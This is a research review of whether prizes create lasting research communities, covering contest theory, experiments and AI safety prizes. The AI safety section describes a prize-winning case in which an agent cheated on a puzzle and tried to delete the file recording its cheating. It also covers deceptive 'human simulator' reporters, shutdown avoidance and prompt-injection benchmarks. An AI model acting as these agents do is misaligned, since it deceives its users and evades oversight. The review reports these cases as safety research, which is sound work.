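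For each of these topics, they found five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same pace for ten years but had not won a prize. They matched the topics on six measures, including papers, citations and newcomers, and then compared them over the next ten years. The gap between a topic and its matches is

Δ = log(Y) − log(M)

where Y is, say, the number of papers on the topic in a given year and M is the average for its five matches. A gap of zero means no difference. Ten years after the prize, the gap for papers was 0.335. Since e^0.335 is about 1.40, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than their matches.

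| Ten years after the prize | Difference from matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers per year | +40% |
| Citations per year | +33% |
| Newcomers to the topic | +37% |
| Scientists continuing to publish on it | +55% |
| Highly cited scientists from the same discipline | +47% |

Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing their first paper. These are close to the right measures of whether a community lasted, and they cover a long enough period and include a comparison group. But the 55% is the difference in the number of scientists who continued, not in the share who stayed. If a topic attracts more newcomers in its third year, it will have more continuing scientists in its eighth, even if people leave at the usual rate. Topics also varied widely around the averages. About 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their matches, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance.

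Jin and colleagues do not claim that the prizes caused the growth. Committee members know their fields and may recognise that a topic is about to grow quickly before the number of papers rises. The extra growth began in the year after the prize, which is fast given how long research takes to plan and publish. Kudymowa and colleagues go further than the study by treating the differences as effects of the prizes, and they rely heavily on them.

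Extra grant money does not seem to explain the growth. For 2,853 topics with funding from the National Institutes of Health, America's main funder of medical research, the number of grants was about the same before and after the prize. New funders made a great difference to lunar landers and driverless cars, but these medical topics already had grants, as did 76% of the topics they were matched with. We can therefore infer little from this finding about a field that has no funder when its prize ends.

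Recognition prizes are only indirect evidence about inducement prizes for other reasons too. By the time a committee honours a topic, at least one eminent scientist has published ten papers on it, and the topic usually has other researchers, students and journals. An inducement prize is often announced before anyone knows whether the problem can be solved. Its losers may also leave the field after months of unpaid work, which recognition prizes don't require.

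Recognition prizes and inducement prizes may also send different signals about a topic. Jin and colleagues discuss the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's argument that an award can mark a topic as promising or suggest that its best work is done. Their results favour the first interpretation for recognition prizes. But when a team wins an inducement prize for reaching a fixed target, outsiders have more reason to think the problem is solved.

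Prize money again seems to matter less than other features. Topics grew most when the winner had taken them up recently. Cash prizes were associated with only 1.9% more growth in citations than prizes without cash, after adjustment for other differences. According to Rethink Priorities, *Status Spillovers* (Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart, 2018) found that researchers whose work was close to a prizewinner's lost citations, and that the winner's gains made up for this only in neglected fields.

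### Following the people who entered

Sigurdson's study of the 2005 DARPA race comes closest to the evidence one would want on an inducement prize, because it follows individual scientists, more than 1,600 including the comparison group. According to Kudymowa and colleagues, entrants had 31% more distinct co-authors per year than the comparison group over the following ten years. They were also more likely to publish with people from other disciplines.

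This is good evidence that a contest can introduce researchers to each other and that the effect can last. But the count includes co-authors in any field, so an entrant who left for medical imaging and found new colleagues there would raise it as much as one who stayed with driverless cars. Scientists who volunteer for a large team project may also have been likely to collaborate more anyway, and matching them on their past records can't fully correct for that.

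Newer work has not gone much further. Agarwal and colleagues cite work from as late as 2026, but they still cite Brunt and colleagues and Khan on inducement prizes, and Jin and colleagues on the growth of topics. Nobody has yet measured whether the community around an inducement prize lasts longer than one in a comparable field without a prize.

A researcher could study whether prize communities lasted by adapting Jin and colleagues' matching method and following the people as well as the papers. A good comparison group would be subjects that sponsors seriously considered but rejected, such as those that lost the public vote for the 2014 Longitude Prize. Few large inducement prizes are old enough to judge, so even a careful study would probably give only a rough answer.

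## Experiments and contest theory: why people enter, stay or leave

Comparisons between fields with and without prizes explain little about why a particular team enters a contest or stays in the field afterwards. A simple economic model describes how much effort teams put into a contest, and a small addition to it gives a condition for staying once the prize is gone. A few experiments show how contest rules change what entrants do, though none of the contests lasted longer than two weeks.

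### The standard model

The usual model works like a raffle in which each unit of effort, in money or time, is a ticket. A team's chance of winning is therefore its share of the total effort by all teams. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who studied how much people spend to win favours from governments. Corchón's *The theory of contests* sets out the basic model and several applications.

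Suppose that n equal teams compete for a purse V. One team puts in effort worth x, and all the teams together put in X. The team's expected gain is

V · x/X − x

An extra dollar of effort raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X². The team keeps adding effort until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected prize money:

V · (X − x)/X² = 1

Because the teams are equal, they all choose the same effort, so X = nx. Substituting this gives

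- effort per team: x = (n − 1)V/n²
- total effort: nx = (n − 1)V/n
- expected gain per team: V/n − x = V/n²

With a purse of $1 million and ten teams, each team spends $90,000, for a total of $900,000. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, worth $100,000 on average, so its expected gain is $10,000. No team can do better by changing only its own spending. If one team spent $100,000 while the others stayed at $90,000, its chance of winning would rise to about 11%, but this would add $9,890 to its expected winnings, less than the extra $10,000 it spent.

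| Teams competing for $1 million | Effort per team | Total effort | Expected gain per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $9,900 | $990,000 | $100 |

As more teams enter, total effort rises, but each team puts in much less, and its expected gain falls with the square of the number of teams. If entering takes a fixed amount of work, such as a month spent learning the problem, teams should keep joining until the expected gain just justifies that work. The number of entrants then grows with the square root of the prize, so a sponsor who wants twice as many teams has to offer four times as much money.

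The number of teams in the ARC Prize grew by 57% between 2020 and 2024, much less than the model predicts. For the increase in the advertised purse, it predicts about seven times as many teams. It predicts between two and three times as many even if one counts only the awards that ARC Prize listed for 2024.

### When teams spend more than the purse

In the model, total effort is always less than the purse. The Ansari XPRIZE teams together spent about ten times the purse, so they must have wanted something besides the money or misjudged their chances.

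The model can allow for other rewards. If the winner also gets contracts and publicity, V should include their value. Some benefits also go to losing teams, which may learn a new skill or enjoy the work.

*Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) models an overconfident player, who judges rivals correctly but overestimates the effect of its own effort by a factor λ. If all ten teams in the example think their effort is twice as effective as it is (λ = 2), each believes it has an 18% chance of winning instead of 10%. The same calculation as before, with 2x in place of x in the team's estimate of its chances, gives an effort of about $149,000 per team. The total is almost $1.5 million, about 50% more than the purse. Each team expects to gain about $33,000 but loses about $49,000 on average.

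With only two teams, the same overconfidence reduces effort, because each thinks it is already comfortably ahead. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* shows that total spending can exceed the prize when the number of players is above a threshold and they are overconfident enough.

Other versions of the model change the timing or the costs. In *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), players act in turn after seeing what earlier players have done, and a few players are enough to spend almost the full value of the prize. A public leaderboard is a little like this, but it shows rivals' scores, not their spending. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) assumes that costs rise with the square of effort. Spending then grows faster than the purse and can exceed it if the purse is large enough, whereas in the standard model the ratio of spending to purse stays the same. But a team that is free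 to stay out would not knowingly accept an expected loss, so other rewards or mistakes are still needed to explain spending above the purse.

A high ratio of teams' spending to the purse, which sponsors like to quote, can mean very different things for a research community, depending on why the teams spent the money. A team that spent heavily to learn a skill or attract customers has a reason to continue after losing, but one that overrated its chances has learned this from the loss and will probably be more careful next time.

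### A condition for staying

In the basic model, effort falls to zero once the prize money is no longer on offer, because the money was the only reason for it. A team will stay only if continuing is worth more to it than the best alternative use of its time.

Let b be what a team gains in a year from working on the problem, apart from the purse, and let a be what it would gain from its best alternative, both after costs. The gains in b can include sales, grants, skills, reputation and enjoyment. If b does not depend on how hard the team works, then in a one-year contest

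- the team enters if b + V/n² > a
- the team stays afterwards if b > a

In the ten-team example, V/n² is only $10,000 because competition uses up most of the purse. Teams with b greater than a would have worked on the problem anyway. The prize attracts only teams whose b is less than $10,000 below a, and they leave when it ends. The contest therefore adds people to the field permanently only if it changes b or a for some entrants. The $90,000 each team has already spent doesn't affect whether it stays, unless the spending left it with skills or equipment that are still useful.

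A contest can raise or lower both a and b. It raises b if it introduces people to good colleagues, produces tools they can all use, or convinces a company that the goal is worth paying for, as the last DARPA road race helped to convince Google. It can lower b if outsiders conclude that the problem is solved. It also raises a when a good result brings offers of other work, so a successful contest may lose its best people to better opportunities. Paul MacCready, for example, had better uses for his methods than building another human-powered aircraft.

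The value of staying probably also depends on how many others stay. As an invented example, suppose each team gives each of the others $2,000 worth of help a year through shared code and ideas, and a team needs $12,000 worth a year to make staying worthwhile. With ten teams, each gets $18,000 worth, and they all stay. If four run out of money and leave, the remaining six get only $10,000 worth each and do better to leave too. The group breaks up even though every member would have preferred to keep it going. A short gap in funding could do lasting damage in this way.

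### One large prize or ten smaller ones

Theorists have also asked how a sponsor should divide the prize money. *The optimal prize structure of symmetric Tullock contests* finds that when the teams are equal, giving it all to the winner produces the most effort, provided the contest has a stable outcome in which they all behave alike. Experiments in a 2012 paper by Sheremeta, Masters and Cason support this. According to KEI's *Annotated Bibliography of Articles and Books on Innovation Prizes*, effort was consistently higher when the winner took everything than when contestants shared the prize in proportion to their results.

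Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, tested the question in a more realistic setting. They ran a weekend contest in the Mexican state of Baja California with Thermo Fisher Scientific, a large laboratory equipment maker. Contestants had 54 hours to design software that would help small clinics share expensive medical equipment. The 132 entrants were 93 individuals and 39 teams of two or three. After sign-up, the researchers randomly assigned half of the entrants to compete for a single prize of $15,000, nearly 80% of a Mexican software developer's annual income. The other half competed for ten prizes, ranging from $6,000 down to $600, with the same total value.

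Similar numbers submitted something in each group of 66 entrants, 22 for the single prize and 20 for the ten prizes. Judges who did not know which group an entry came from rated the single-prize entries higher for novelty, at 3.2 against 2.6 on a five-point scale. A gap of that size would appear by chance only about 4% of the time. The single-prize entries were also slightly better overall, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The single-prize entries were probably more novel because contestants have more reason to try something unusual when second place pays nothing.

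Graff Zivin and Lyons also report that teams, unlike individuals, submitted more work when competing for the single prize. This result is weak because it comes from only 39 teams, and it needs repeating before a sponsor relies on it.

The experiment provides limited evidence about entry because participants signed up without knowing how the money would be divided. In a survey after the contest, most people in both groups said they preferred several prizes, as did the eventual winner of the $15,000. Advertising a single prize might therefore have deterred some of them from entering or made them less willing to return. Ten prizes also give money to more teams, although $600 is too little to keep anyone in a field for long.

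### More rivals

The standard model predicts that each team will try less hard as rivals join. Several economists have concluded from similar models that sponsors should restrict entry, and some put the ideal number of contestants at two. If they are right, getting a good result would conflict seriously with building a research community, which needs more than two teams.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, examined the conflict with records from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. In its regular competitions, programmers have 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scores their answers. TopCoder divides them into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who compete mainly against each other. Some rooms have fewer because people sign up but don't appear. The paper could therefore compare rooms that had the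 same problem but different numbers of rivals, while allowing for differences in skill. It used 9,661 such observations from 2001 to 2007, nearly all with between 15 and 20 competitors.

The average score was 283, and each additional rival lowered it by 4.6 points. Going from 15 to 20 people therefore lowered it by about 8%. The standard model predicts that the same increase would reduce effort per person by 24%, but a score does not measure effort directly, so only the direction of the change is comparable.

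The best score in the room hardly changed, because each extra person also added a chance of an exceptionally good answer. The net effect depended on the problem. An extra rival lowered the best score by 5.5 points on problems from a single area, such as simple mathematics, but raised it by about 2 points on problems that combined several areas, where it was less obvious how to begin. Average scores fell for both kinds of problem.

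Open entry therefore makes most sense when nobody knows which approach will work. Many research problems are like this, which helps sponsors who want many entrants as well as a solution. But the typical contestant still did slightly worse in a larger room, and most of the people a community would need to keep are typical contestants.

About three-quarters of the contests in the sample offered no cash, and additional rivals lowered average scores in these too. TopCoder's managers saw little difference in performance between contests with and without prize money. Programmers cared about their public ratings, partly because companies such as Google and Microsoft encouraged some job applicants to get one. For these people, b was evidently large enough without a cash prize. But TopCoder still paid to run the contests and employers still valued the ratings, so this is not an example of people continuing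 after the sponsor left.

### Sharing work during a contest

A contest can waste effort if several teams secretly solve the same problem. Challenge Works summarises a 1983 model by the economist Brian Wright in which duplication and secrecy can push the teams' combined costs above the value of the solution. Making contestants share their work as they go would reduce duplication but might discourage them, since a rival could copy a good idea and win with it.

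Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a two-week experiment in which 733 TopCoder members wrote programs to solve a genetics problem from Harvard Medical School quickly and accurately. They divided the members at random into three groups of about 244, matched for skill. In one group, members could see each other's scores but not their code. In another, they could open and reuse every submission as soon as it arrived. A third, mixed group kept its code secret in the first week and shared it in the second. All three groups had the same prize budget, but when code was open, half of the money went to people whose earlier work the top contestants credited.

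| | Secret | Secret, then shared | Shared throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Times people opened others' code | – | 654 | 1,359 |
| Best score, out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Sharing reduced participation and effort. Fewer people submitted anything, and those who did sent in about three versions each instead of seven. They also reported working an average of 10 hours instead of 14, though only 60% of them answered that question. Yet the sharing group produced the best program. Its members quickly found out which methods were promising and improved on them, while many people in the secret group spent their time on unproductive methods.

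Submissions may have dropped partly because people who can read a rival's code need fewer experiments of their own. There was also only one group of each kind, so it is risky to generalise. A single brilliant early submission could have lifted everybody's scores in the sharing group, although the mixed group's results fell between the other two, as one would expect if sharing was the cause. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the sharing group's better result may not hold for other problems. If the most popular early approach had been a dead end, the whole sharing group might have followed it.

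The most interesting result for a research community is probably how much people read each other's work. Of the 33 people in the sharing group who submitted code, 30 had opened someone else's, as had more than 40 people who never submitted anything. These readers would not have appeared on a leaderboard, but some may have learned enough to contribute later. The ARC Prize's rules are closest to the mixed group's, since teams can keep their methods private for most of a round but must publish them to win money.

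### From two weeks to five years

In all three studies, the contest ended before anybody had to decide whether to stay in a field. A programmer can spend 75 minutes or a weekend on a problem without giving up a job or a degree, so the best alternative use of that time matters far less than it would to someone considering five years of work on the same problem. The contestants also didn't need to find a new funder, and the organisers had chosen tasks that people could make progress on in the time available.

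Effort during a contest may be a poor guide to what happens later. The secret group in the genetics experiment looked healthier by the usual measures, with more entrants and three times as many submissions. But its members could not read each other's code, and the sharing group finished with a better program that any of its members could open and reuse. The experiment ended with the contest, so we don't know which group would have been more likely to keep working on genetics.

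Researchers could still trace the people who took part, but they would be unlikely to learn much. If 20% of the active contestants in the sharing group were still working on genetics five years later, compared with 10% in the secret group, that would be a large effect. But it would mean about seven people against five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

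## AI safety prizes since 2017 and what followed them

None of the contests in the previous section lasted long enough for anyone to take up a new line of work. AI safety prizes are more likely to have led people to do so, because several of their organisers wanted recruits as well as solutions. When the first of these prizes opened in 2017, few people worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

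Only that first prize ended more than five years ago, so the verdict on the others is provisional. Ideas and people are also worth judging separately, because researchers who never heard of a contest may still be working on its question years later, while its entrants may have moved on to other problems in AI safety.

### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize from November 2017 to December 2018, with money from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Entrants could submit any new idea about alignment, whether technical, philosophical or strategic, as long as they had published it recently. Entries had no minimum length, and many were posts on LessWrong, a web forum where much early alignment work appeared. The organisers picked the winners by their own judgement and sent comments to many entrants.

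| Round | Period | Entries | Awards | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November to December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

The amounts in the organisers' four announcements add up to $60,000. The wiki page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, edited by NunoSempere, lists the same amount for each round but gives a total of $50,000, which looks like an addition error.

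Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano tripled the planned purse of $5,000 because the first round went so well (*Announcement*, 2018). Scott Garrabrant won first prize for a post that classified the ways in which a measure stops being useful once somebody optimises for it. Garrabrant said the post was a 20% finished draft and would probably have stayed one without the prize. A reader then worked with Garrabrant to turn it into a paper. Vanessa Kosoy, who won the third round with an essay on a research agenda, thought the essay would have come much later or not at all. But Garrabrant and Kosoy already worked for a research institute in the field, so although the prize changed what they wrote, it probably did not affect whether they worked on alignment.

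Alexander Turner was closer to a newcomer. While studying and doing research on the design of molecules, Turner spent five to ten hours a week on ways to stop an AI system from causing harmful side effects, and won in both the third and fourth rounds. Even in this case, the prize may not have been what brought Turner into the field, since Turner had developed the first idea for an application to an AI research centre.

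Some readers complained that the prize rewarded work that would have happened anyway. In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave first prize to a 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, and one reader objected that it had obviously been under way before the contest. A reply, apparently from Christiano, argued that refusing to pay for such work would leave the money with the funder instead of a researcher, and would push every entrant to pretend that the prize had made the difference. These are good reasons for rewarding quality, but doing so put some people off. One had stopped paying attention to the contest because the winners mostly seemed to be people who "would have done their work anyway", and another had felt discouraged because the winning entries were so polished.

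After the third round drew only 12 participants, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) concluded that two and a half months might be too short and kept the fourth round open until the end of the year, but it drew only ten. The prize money was now $2,000 per entry, up from less than $375 in the first round. The standard contest model predicts that better odds will attract people back, and a reader argued the same in the discussion of Mowshowitz and Slepnev's final *Announcement*. One organiser replied that people cared more about prestige than about a chance of $5,000, and that a contest loses prestige as entries fall, which reduces entries further. The figures fit the organiser's explanation better than the model, though the novelty had also worn off.

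Although the organisers could have offered more money, they stopped because judging took a lot of time and one of them found it "not fun to work on a project without growth". After reading the comments, this organiser decided that a prize for the best work was the wrong approach, because beginners needed gradual rewards, and that it would be better to pay for study and mentoring.

The five-year mark passed at the end of 2023. Alignment research is now much larger than it was in 2018, and it easily meets the test for a lasting community. The prize probably enlarged the field only very slightly. Its seventeen awards went to just fourteen people, most of them already active in the field, and far bigger causes of growth came later, above all the success of large language models. Some winners stayed. In July 2023, Ryan Carey, who had won $2,500 in the last round for work on AI systems that accept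 correction, was about to present a conference paper on shutting such systems down safely, according to a comment under Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023).

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that ran a contest with much more prize money in January and February 2022. The contest was on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report the information it contains.

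The organisers' standard example is a diamond in a guarded room. An AI system receives video from a camera in the room and predicts what the video will show. A thief could put a picture of the room in front of the camera, so that the video looks normal after the diamond has gone. The system's internal calculations may still represent the theft. Its developers can train another program, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions about the room, but they can check its answers only in cases they understand themselves. Two kinds of reporter would pass that check: a "direct translator", which reports what the system's calculations represent, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the video would believe and so would say after the theft that the diamond is safe.

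Entrants had to propose a way to train the reporter that would produce the direct translator. Under the rules in Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal won at least $5,000 if it survived all the counterexamples already published, even if the judges could defeat it with a new one.

One group of proposals relied on continuity. Suppose a thief makes ten attempts, putting the screen up faster each time, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. What happens in the room is almost the same on the ninth and tenth attempts, so a direct translator's answers should hardly change, while a human simulator would switch abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the system's internal state has barely changed. The judges' counterexample was a system that describes the world internally in something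 like sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 it had offered for an especially promising new idea. Its staff judged the entries and admitted that their standards had been slightly inconsistent between the first and second halves of the contest. They found several new tricks and counterexamples, but most proposals followed approaches they had already considered.

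As research, this was a modest return on $274,000. But a major purpose under the rules was to help people "start contributing", and the organisers also hoped to find future employees. At least one winner, Jacob Hilton, later joined the staff of the Alignment Research Center. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists him as winning $10,000 for one proposal and sharing $5,000 for another. Some entrants also cooperated. In the discussion of the first-round results, one entrant who had won money for an earlier idea asked to share a quarter of it with another whose comment had helped.

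Research on the question has continued since the contest. Shortly afterwards, Mark Xu, one of the organisers, put the chance of a complete solution at about one in three and expected significant progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center followed with a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, a mathematical problem that had become central to its approach. Other researchers took up more practical versions of the question. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the same two reporters. It trains a language model under supervision of varying quality and tells the model how good the supervision is, in the hope that it will later answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking.

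Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested a closely related problem on real models. They trained one model, for instance, to give advice that assumed the user was a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. Another program then used various tools to try to discover the secret. The most effective methods began the model's reply for it, with words such as "My secret is", and let it continue, without looking inside the model. This problem is easier than the one in the contest because the researchers had planted the secrets and could check the answers. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, a co-author, is quite possibly the Sam Marks who won $20,000 in the contest.

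*MechELK* (2026) uses the contest's name for the problem but credits a 2023 paper with introducing it, although the original report came out in 2021, before the prize opened. People can evidently work on the idea without knowing where it came from. That is good for the idea, but it makes the contest's influence very hard to trace. Some of the later work would surely have followed from the report alone. The five-year mark is in February 2027. So far the research question has survived, with many new people working on it, but the 2022 entrants have not lasted as a group.

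### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, offered up to $250,000 in prizes, including a grand prize of $100,000, for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Larger models usually do better, and the organisers thought the exceptions might reveal cases where training encourages behaviour that people don't want.

One winning task asks a model to finish the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in the word "heavy". Small models sometimes do this, but larger ones tend to write "fonder" because they have memorised the saying more thoroughly.

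In another task, hindsight neglect, the model has to judge whether somebody was right to take a bet. The prompt contains several correctly answered examples in which good bets happened to win and bad bets to lose, followed by a good bet that lost. Small models answer more or less at random, while larger ones pick up the misleading pattern and judge the bet by its result. In the contest's results, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces, accuracy falls below the level of guessing once training uses about 10²² operations.

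The prize attracted over 80 submissions. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000, and the organisers gave no first or second prizes because they found no robust problem that seemed important for the long term. They were right to be cautious, because a study the following year tested a wider range of models and found that performance on many of the tasks recovered in the largest models (recounted in Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, *On the Limits of Scale*, 2026).

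Researchers have since looked for the same effect in models that reason at length before they answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) includes a test in which an easy counting question was hidden among irrelevant mathematical puzzles. All the Claude models in the test became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, whereas OpenAI's o3 stayed nearly perfect.

Saxena and colleagues compared 19 models that can read images as well as text. They made 10,434 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same family on one type of question. In 375 of them (3.6%), the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly. Many of these cases could be chance, since only 133 pass an ordinary significance test, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. But some of the differences are large. On a jigsaw task, a small model scored 84% and a much larger model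 from the same family scored 60%, and other pairs showed the same reversal.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that large models did worse than small ones on between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in ordinary benchmarks. On those problems, small models scored 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had selected the problems on which large models did worse.

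The people who link the contest to this later work are more often organisers than entrants. Ethan Perez, who helped to run the prize, is an author of the 2025 study. So is Pasquale Minervini of the University of Edinburgh, who also worked with Saxena on the 2026 study and was not among the prize's winners. By October 2026, four years after the contest closed, people who had not won prizes in it were citing and building on its results. This looks more like a topic within language model research than a separate community, since these researchers already had other subjects, colleagues and conferences. Still, for about $55,000, the prize gave the topic a name and a public set of tasks.

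### The AI Alignment Awards and their judges

Measurable tasks like these suit a contest well, but some alignment problems are much harder to score. The AI Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022, offered up to $100,000 for progress on two of them (*Announcing AI Alignment Awards*).

- Goal misgeneralisation happens when an AI system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Entrants had to say how to detect or prevent it.
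- The shutdown problem is to design a system that lets people switch it off, does not try to make them do so, and otherwise does its job well.

Critics objected to the judging before the contest had properly begun. One calculated that the four main judges had, between them, one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference. Someone helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize warned that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small circle of AI safety researchers would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. The same person thought the Inverse Scaling Prize shared some of these faults but partly made up for them with more precise criteria, a broader panel and outside reviewers. A researcher who had published on shutdown methods called the Awards an essay contest and thought two judges held a minority view of what a solution would have to look like.

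The organisers replied that established researchers were not their main audience. They also argued that nobody had yet defined these problems precisely enough for exact scoring, and that few people had thought about them as much as the judges had. They had consulted several machine-learning researchers, none of whom found the plan extremely weird. The first critic was unconvinced and guessed that more than 60% of the people in one university laboratory would react badly.

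The organisers were right not to score entries with an exact measure, because that would have made the contest about something other than the shutdown problem. But they could have invited better-known judges without changing the question, as one critic suggested, adding that this would be easy. The results don't show who stayed away, so they can't be used to tell whether the choice of judges put people off.

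*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports 118 submissions and seven main prizes totaling $61,000. The largest, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley for work on the shutdown problem. Thornley first proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. To avoid this, Thornley proposed dropping the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. If the agent has no preference between being shut down now and later, and a small improvement to either option doesn't create one, it has no reason to interfere with its shutdown button. One judge, Nate Soares, called the entry "a great start" but wanted it shorter and more thorough in places.

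Thornley kept working on this idea, and in 2024 published experiments with colleagues in which they trained simple agents along these lines. Perez and three co-authors won another prize, of $6,000, for a method of generating tests with language models, which had found new cases of inverse scaling. Only the co-authors received money, because Perez had advised the contest. Jan Betley, who won one of the $1,000 honourable mentions, became lead author of a well-known 2025 paper on emergent misalignment, the discovery that training a model on a narrow harmful task can make it behave badly in general. Betley stayed in AI safety but became known for work on a different problem from the contest's. These three careers are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about the other hundred or so entrants.

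### SafeBench and the Misalignment Bounty

Other researchers can take up a benchmark more easily than an essay. SafeBench, a competition for new tests of AI risks, offered $250,000 in prizes funded by the foundation Schmidt Sciences. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark measured safety, how much good it would do if models improved on it, and how easy it was to use. The competition received nearly 100 submissions, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), which also reported the results. Three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each.

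One of the three first prizes went to Cybench, which tests models on 40 professional-level hacking exercises. By the time of the award, the American and British governments' AI institutes and Anthropic had used it to test leading models. Another first prize went to AgentDojo, which tests whether an AI assistant follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. It has 97 realistic tasks and more than 600 security tests, and other researchers can add their own.

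Cybench already had early users, which suggests that it would have spread without the prize. Like several other winning benchmarks, it had appeared as an ordinary research paper in 2024, months before the result. For the teams behind these benchmarks, the award worked much like a recognition prize. It may have encouraged other teams to design safety benchmarks, but a list of winners doesn't show how many. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, as the ARC puzzles did, so the people who maintain and replace them matter more in the long run than any single test. The award's five-year mark is in 2030.

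Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a far cheaper contest in August and September 2025. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which Palisade asked for reproducible examples of AI agents doing things their users had not intended. The organisers ran each submission with an agent built on OpenAI's o3, used a language model to pick out promising cases, and had people make the final choice. Nine entries won between $250 and $1,000.

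In the top entry, an agent was told to solve an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle by working out every move itself, without writing a program. It wrote one anyway. When the puzzle software detected the cheating and created a file to record it, the agent tried to delete the file.

| Contest | Entries | Money awarded | Money per entry | What people submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | About 100 | $60,000 | $600 | Posts and papers |
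| ELK contest | 197 | $274,000 | $1,400 | Training methods |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | Over 80 | $55,000 | Under $700 | Sets of test questions |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | $66,000 | $560 | Essays and papers |
| SafeBench | Nearly 100 | $250,000 | $2,500 | Benchmarks |
| Misalignment Bounty | 295 | $3,750 | $13 | Prompts with a test environment |

The bounty attracted the most entries for by far the least money, partly because a clever prompt takes less work than a benchmark and partly because many more people knew how to use AI agents by 2025. Still, the comparison suggests that sponsors who only want many entrants can get them cheaply, which is consistent with the farm-machinery medals and the first ARC contest. Turtayev and colleagues published the submissions for others to study, but they warn that entrants could keep adjusting a prompt until the agent misbehaved, so the collection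 shows what agents can do under pressure, not how often they do it.

### Martian's interpretability prize

In December 2025 the company Martian announced a $1 million prize for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers. Martian lists four possible criticisms of the field: its explanations often don't generalise, engineers rarely use its tools, its successes cover only narrow cases, and its methods don't scale to the largest models. It will judge papers by how much progress they could make on these problems.

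The company prefers work on models that write code, because researchers can run a program, inspect each step and check whether the result is correct. It would also like benchmarks with a known answer, such as a model with an implanted secret for researchers to recover. Cywiński and colleagues had released such models two months earlier, so the prize may support research that grew partly out of the questions in the ELK contest.

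Martian avoided some of the criticism that the AI Alignment Awards had attracted. Nine researchers, including several academics with long publication records, commented on its call for proposals, though they were not necessarily judges of the entries. Part of the money is for grants, so people can receive support for a promising plan before they have results. Applications were due by February 2026, and it is much too early to look for a lasting effect. Several AI companies and universities already had interpretability research teams, so at best the prize will enlarge the field.

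### A field that did not depend on its prizes

Several people appear in more than one of these contests. John Maxwell won $2,000 in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, and somebody of that name received another $2,000 for an early ELK proposal four years later. Perez helped to organise one contest and won an award in another. Betley co-authored the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests language models on facts about themselves and won $20,000 in SafeBench. Such overlap would be expected in a research community, but no single prize created this one. Its members met on LessWrong, in companies and at universities, and would have continued to do so without any one of the contests.

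People who lost in 2022 and wanted to continue had plenty of other funding to apply for, whereas the teams in DARPA's last road race had to wait for Google to invest in their field. In 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy gave first prizes of $50,000 each in a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk, which attracted 135 submissions. It had also recommended $6.3 million over three years for a single forecasting institute. More recently, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) awarded grants to 60 alignment projects.

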